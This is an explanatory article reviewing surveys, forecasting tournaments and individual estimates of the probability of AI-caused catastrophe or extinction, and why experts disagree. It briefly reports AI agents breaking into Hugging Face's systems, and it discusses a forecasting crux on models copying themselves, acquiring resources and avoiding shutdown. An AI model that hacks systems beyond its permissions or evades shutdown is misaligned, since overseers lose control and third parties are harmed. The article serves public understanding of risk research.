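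If the risk from AI is low partly because models have limited abilities, it will stay low only while those limits last. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), reviewers with access to extensive unpublished data examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic lists the possibility that dangerous capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its own case.

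## What experts and forecasters say about the probability

Researchers have to rely on people's judgment to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the answers people give range from zero to near certainty. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but part arises because surveys have asked different groups about different disasters over different periods.

### Forecasts made in 2026

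The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record on short-range questions. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, as the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

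| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who gave both answers for 2100 and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall chance at 6%. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, so AI would account for most of the risk.

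These are not probabilities of extinction, and the same expert would probably give a much lower figure for sudden extinction. The definition also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, so someone certain of that outcome could truthfully answer 0%. The round closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the panellists may think differently now.

The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would grow enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier shocks to prompt governments to step in before that happened.

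A looser definition of catastrophe produces far higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Assuming no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average was 21.5%, compared with the LEAP panel's estimate of 1% by 2030 even with rapid progress.

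Most of that gap probably comes from the threshold. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected one cyberattack as expensive as Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, could therefore give a high probability without expecting many people to die. The study also averaged the experts' answers, whereas the LEAP figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition was more lenient than those of forecasting tournaments. They also warn that nobody assessed the chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes happening, since the risks are likely to be correlated.

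### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The figure people quote most often comes from an earlier survey. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a Californian research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, wrote to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, replied, and the group published the results in January 2024. The main question was how likely they considered "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

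AI Impacts asked about similar outcomes in other words, and gave some versions of the question only to some respondents.

| What the researchers estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
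| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different researchers answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording alone doubled the median, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction was 38% on one wording and 51% on another.

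The 38% comes from the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, which assumes that AI can already outperform people at everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, includes this condition when it quotes the figure, but many other sources leave it out. A researcher who answered 10% but thought such AI had only a 50% chance of ever existing would put the overall risk closer to 5%. The question also mentions human extinction only as an example, so respondents could have had other terrible futures in mind, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

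The main question has the same problem, since it combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher could answer 16% while thinking literal extinction almost impossible. The question is about existential catastrophe, so reports that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" overstate their answers.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These views are consistent, because someone can expect a good outcome and still think a disaster is possible.

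### Why the mean is three times the median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and it stays the same however extreme the highest answers are. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few high answers can raise it a lot. Estimates of the probability of disaster are especially prone to this because most are close to zero and can't go much lower, while a worried minority can go as high as 100%.

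Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%, almost exactly as in the survey. The two highest answers make up 120 of the 176 percentage points in the total. If both had been 20%, the mean would be under 9% and the median would still be 5%.

The median describes a typical researcher but doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. The mean does, but almost nobody in a group like this holds a view close to it. Neither figure is "the probability according to scientists", and because answers range from 0% to 70%, the spread is at least as informative as either average.

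### The tournament of 2022

A busy researcher may fill in a survey in a few minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something slower in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, describes 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, who went through four stages of estimating and debating. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The medians for disasters caused by AI were:

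| Median forecast in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely. Because the same people estimated both outcomes, these figures are the clearest evidence of how much the choice of outcome matters. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably stop short of extinction.

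The time period matters even more. The superforecasters' median for extinction was one in a million by 2030 and about one in 260 by 2100, nearly 4,000 times higher. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. The researchers surveyed may have expected almost all of the danger to fall within that time, or many of them may have picked 5% as a round number for "unlikely but serious" and would have done so for almost any period.

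People also disagreed widely within each group. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear war and engineered disease, but the gap between them was widest for AI, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on these risks. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

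The experts' 12% in 2022 can't be compared directly with the LEAP panel's 2% to 10% in 2026, because the two panels contain different people and the later one answered separately for slow and rapid progress. No published survey has asked the same experts the tournament's questions again, so it is unclear whether experts have become less worried.

### Surveys with other questions

Some researchers object to asking for probabilities of extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the AI Impacts questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. If many doubters did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. The results could also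 understate it, since people who find the subject too alarming or too controversial may decline as well. Because 85% of the people invited did not answer, the direction of any bias is unknown.

The AAAI's panel on the future of AI research, which published its report in March 2025, surveyed 475 people but did not ask them for the probability of extinction. According to the summary in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The first result concerned the methods of the time, not whether AGI would be dangerous or whether some other method would produce it, though people often cite it against the extinction argument.

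O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London also ran their own survey. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of the people contacted. Their response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

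O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. Their result is good evidence of what concerned researchers in 2024, and it shows that extinction was not a main worry for most of them. But it is weak evidence of how probable they thought extinction was. A person may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening. The 3% figure and the AI Impacts median of 5% could therefore both be accurate for the same population.

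Two surveys from 2026 asked about policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Its report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, says 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate to keep the United States ahead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Neither result implies a particular probability, since someone who thinks catastrophe 2% likely may be more willing to slow down than someone who thinks it 20% likely.

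### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts counted researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences as experts. They know how to build AI systems, but the probability of extinction also depends on biology, war, economics and government behavior, which few of them study. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many also have limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The LEAP panel draws on more fields. Of the 277 experts in an earlier round, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks.

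Specialists in existential risk have thought about the question for longer, but most of them chose the field because they were already worried. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting of leaders in that field gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a higher mean, 50.5%, among non-experts who answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before a public event at Harvard. They had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so they were not a random sample of the public.

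Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, were much less worried. In March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points, according to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The typical estimate can therefore be 3%, 5%, 25% or 50% depending on who is asked, so advocates on either side can cite a survey that supports their position.

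Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and their answers varied far less than those of human researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models, so they should not be counted as 241 more opinions.

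### What individuals have said

Newspapers quote individuals' estimates more often than survey results. They usually call these estimates "P(doom)", slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The best-known estimates refer to quite different events.

| Person | Date | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
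| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | AI as an existential threat, after allowing for other people's opinions |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

Christiano, who later led research at the American government's AI safety institute, looks more pessimistic than Bengio, but in the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. Bengio's figure also included misuse by people. He had combined an even chance of human-level AI within a decade with a more than even chance that either the AI or its users would turn it against humanity on a large scale. Hinton has said his own impression was above 50%, but he also gave a lower figure because other informed people were less worried. That lower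 figure already reflects other people's views, so averaging published estimates partly counts the same opinions twice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is at the high end, with an estimate above 95%. That estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence, as the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. He campaigns to prevent this, which would make little sense if he thought extinction was certain either way.

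Heads of AI companies have also given estimates. The same treaty proposal quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. It is unclear exactly which outcomes that description covers.

The best-known doubters mostly decline to give a number, though LeCun has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell publicly debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023, arguing that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Mitchell's main objection is that the scenarios assume a machine could outwit everyone yet fail to understand what people want. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks people are too numerous, scattered and resourceful for AI to kill them all easily. But he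 fears serious harm from unreliable systems in the wrong hands, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind most of these estimates. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They expect people to stay in control by ordinary means such as audits, security and limits on what systems may do. They do not claim to have shown that catastrophe is impossible, and they would rather make society resilient than rely on any one forecast.

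Of these people, Christiano changed his view most clearly in 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His earlier estimates counted from whenever powerful AI was built. The new statement gives no percentage, but it places the danger much sooner. The positions of LeCun and Mitchell described here date from before AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems, so they are weak evidence of what either would say now.

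### The warnings of September 2026

Christiano was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI and who announced on X in the second week of September that he was leaving Anthropic. Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who still leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

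Others then gave estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that the conditions attached to them differed. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

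As the figures spread, people quickly dropped the conditions attached to them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but a few paragraphs later describes his estimate as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The earlier date resembles Coxon's "end of the decade", but Coxon gave no percentage. Shendruk was arguing that such figures have no data behind them, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

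Hubinger's estimate is far above those of the forecasting panels. The median LEAP expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, and by an earlier date. He had evidence that outsiders lack, because he works with models before their release. He also works among people who focus on this danger, at a company whose founders started it because they feared that danger.

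Some sceptics suspected a commercial motive for the warnings, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and frightening warnings can make a product look powerful. That motive does not fit Coxon well, because he gave up his job and accused his employer of recklessness. It is more plausible for executives, but it would not show that the warnings were false. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that percentages of this kind were "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation was still controllable, though he too wanted governments to regulate. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has warned about superintelligence for years, said that the fear of extinction did not concern current systems and that human misuse was the greater risk over the next year or two.

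The September statements are evidence that several well-informed people at leading companies considered extinction a serious possibility within years. They can't be treated as a survey, because journalists looked for people with striking figures, and a researcher who privately thought the risk was one in a thousand had little reason to say so that week.

### What a signature can show

Like the 2023 statement on extinction, later appeals have collected signatures rather than probability estimates. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023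 statement but were not among the signatories of this one at its launch.

The change in signatories shows how much support depends on what a statement asks for. A chief executive could call extinction risk a priority without giving anything up, but supporting a prohibition would have meant opposing his own company's plans. The introduction to the 2025 statement mentioned economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control as well as extinction, so a signatory could support the ban without thinking extinction likely. Bannon and Rice probably had different reasons from Hinton, and perhaps from each other.

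In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On slowing down, they said only that the world "may need the option to buy time". AFP described this as a call for a coordinated slowdown, but someone who hoped never to use that option could have signed.

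A signature on an appeal is good evidence that the signatory was willing to support its text publicly. A long list of qualified signatories therefore refutes the claim that no serious scientist is worried, and it can show that concern extends to people whose careers would suffer from a slowdown. It cannot show what proportion of scientists agree, because an appeal does not record disagreement and nobody counts the people who read it without signing.

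The field is so large that a long list of signatories doesn't show how widely AI researchers share its view. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers in a little over four years. If the 3% who named existential risk as their greatest worry were typical, that would be about 5,000 researchers, enough to fill an impressive list even though the other 97% worried more about something else. A list of 5,000 names could also come from a field where half the researchers agreed with the appeal but most had never heard of it.

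## Why experts disagree, and whether their probabilities can guide policy

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about an AI catastrophe and half doubtful, and paid them to debate the risk for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. This suggests that hearing different arguments is not the only reason experts disagree about extinction.

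### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute found them partly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. These were usually questions that events would settle by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

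Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Bostrom's. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded permanent rule by machines over a large and prosperous human population.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

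In a final survey, each group could describe the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The two groups' medians were still 32% and 1% when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so the dispute was not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

The crux that did most to narrow the gap between the two groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by the end of 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The concerned group's median probability for this was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. In one pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues use as an example, the concerned participant put the risk at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities or lower it to 19.4% if they did not. The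 sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. A positive finding would widen the gap between them, and a negative one, which both thought more likely, would narrow it. On average, the answer would narrow their gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one point.

The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't clearly settle that question, since the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and never had to survive elsewhere. It came closer to meeting the conditions of another crux: whether developers would try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.2%.

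For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Two of those five, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, issued warnings in September 2026, but the sceptics' answers suggest that these would have persuaded few sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected that anything able to convince people who reason as they do would convince them too, and were not simply deferring to their peers.

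### Different dates and different starting points

The groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes from AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
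| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Judging by these figures, the dispute appears to be partly about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (sceptics put the probability at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use what they had built.

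The agreement about the next thousand years is weaker than it looks, because the question combined extinction with outcomes that most people would survive. The two groups' median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast events centuries ahead.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. The concerned group thought of how many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and believed that humanity would survive only if many things went right. Both groups multiplied probabilities, as Carlsmith did, and this method makes an outcome look less likely the more steps a person thinks it requires. Arguing about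 any one step does little to settle whether extinction or survival should be treated as the outcome that requires many steps.

The study was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the results do not show how AI researchers in general reason. They do cast doubt on the idea that all informed people would agree if they talked for long enough. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

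### Tools and agents

Unlike the sceptics in that project, many AI researchers have not studied the case for worry. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics, who rated their agreement with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

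The clusters are tendencies, and many people did not fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable if they thought the danger was real but exaggerated.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety, and those who knew them were more worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

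Concern about AI risk could also lead to familiarity with safety concepts, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and to take jobs in it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, but they could have made up more than a third of the roughly 26 people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

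Two experiments help to decide between these explanations. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages and found no clear difference between the groups in how their views changed. Three of the passages warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the institute's project spent 80 hours on the subject and their views hardly changed. Ignorance probably explains why some researchers have never considered the question, and it may well explain some confident dismissals, but it does not explain the views of the best-informed sceptics.

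Several percentages from Field's survey resemble those from the AAAI's survey, and it is easy to attribute them to the wrong one.

| Figure | Survey | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | AAAI | Thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI |
| 77% | AAAI | Preferred an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly |
| 77% | Field | Thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
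| 42% | Field | Thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about |
| 21% | Field | Knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well |

Field's abstract gives the third figure as 78%. It also describes the 21% as everyone who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates the experts' familiarity with it.

### Who has been right so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but many of the forecasters also made predictions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language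 models scored far higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had predicted 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI developments that later occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. This comparison favours people who expect a lot to happen, because it leaves out predicted developments that did not occur. But the errors on the tests were all in the same direction.

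Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

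Forecasters who were wrong about AI progress may still be right about extinction, because progress is only one part of the estimate. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If one of them had reached a 0.12% risk by multiplying that figure by the chance of a catastrophe once such AI existed, becoming certain that the AI would arrive would raise the risk only to 0.13%. Most of their confidence that extinction was unlikely came from other beliefs, such as that killing everyone is difficult and that societies would react to early harm, and high AI test scores do not refute those beliefs.

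The errors weaken two of the sceptics' other arguments. Some had said that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and faster progress makes that less convincing. They had also assumed that the world changes slowly, which has repeatedly proved wrong in AI. That is a good reason to raise a very low estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't show by how much. The experts' better record on test scores doesn't prove that their 3% estimate for extinction was right either, since someone can predict AI's capabilities well without being able to predict its effects.

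### How soon

Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AI will surpass experts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happened this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

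The two milestones differ. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "every" occupation is stricter than "virtually all" tasks, because one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, months before the AI Futures Project published its update. These differences could explain part of the two-decade gap, but probably not most of it.

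Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years of surpassing experts, but one expects AI to surpass experts in 2028 and the other in 2050. The first would put the chance of extinction by 2048 at 10% and the second at zero, though both would say 10% for extinction by 2100. Different timelines can therefore explain much of the disagreement about the next few decades, but less of the disagreement about the whole century, unless a later arrival makes AI safer by leaving more time for research and regulation.

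Given this uncertainty, Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that governments may act too late if they wait until AGI is clearly close, because laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. Before ChatGPT, he writes, most AI researchers, including himself, did not expect its abilities for decades. His argument requires only that nobody can rule out short timelines, and the record of recent forecasts supports that.

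### The case that the numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, object to using any of these probabilities in public policy. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that two suggested candidates, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, give no information about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating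 from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current AI.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

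That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Results from the 2023 project also support this criticism. Concerned participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI first caused two disasters with growing death tolls. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a later version.

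Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on ordinary questions cannot show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. G is therefore wrong on only a fraction ε of the questions, and under the usual logarithmic scoring rule each error worsens the score by an average of the order of ε. This makes G's average score worse by about ε², or one part in ten thousand. Luck affects the scores far more than that, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it would take about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, questions to show that F was better.

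That total assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both in nearly the same way, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. But the tournament had produced only 38 settled questions after almost three years, so track records still can't distinguish someone who is right to say "one in a million" from someone who is wrong to say "1%".

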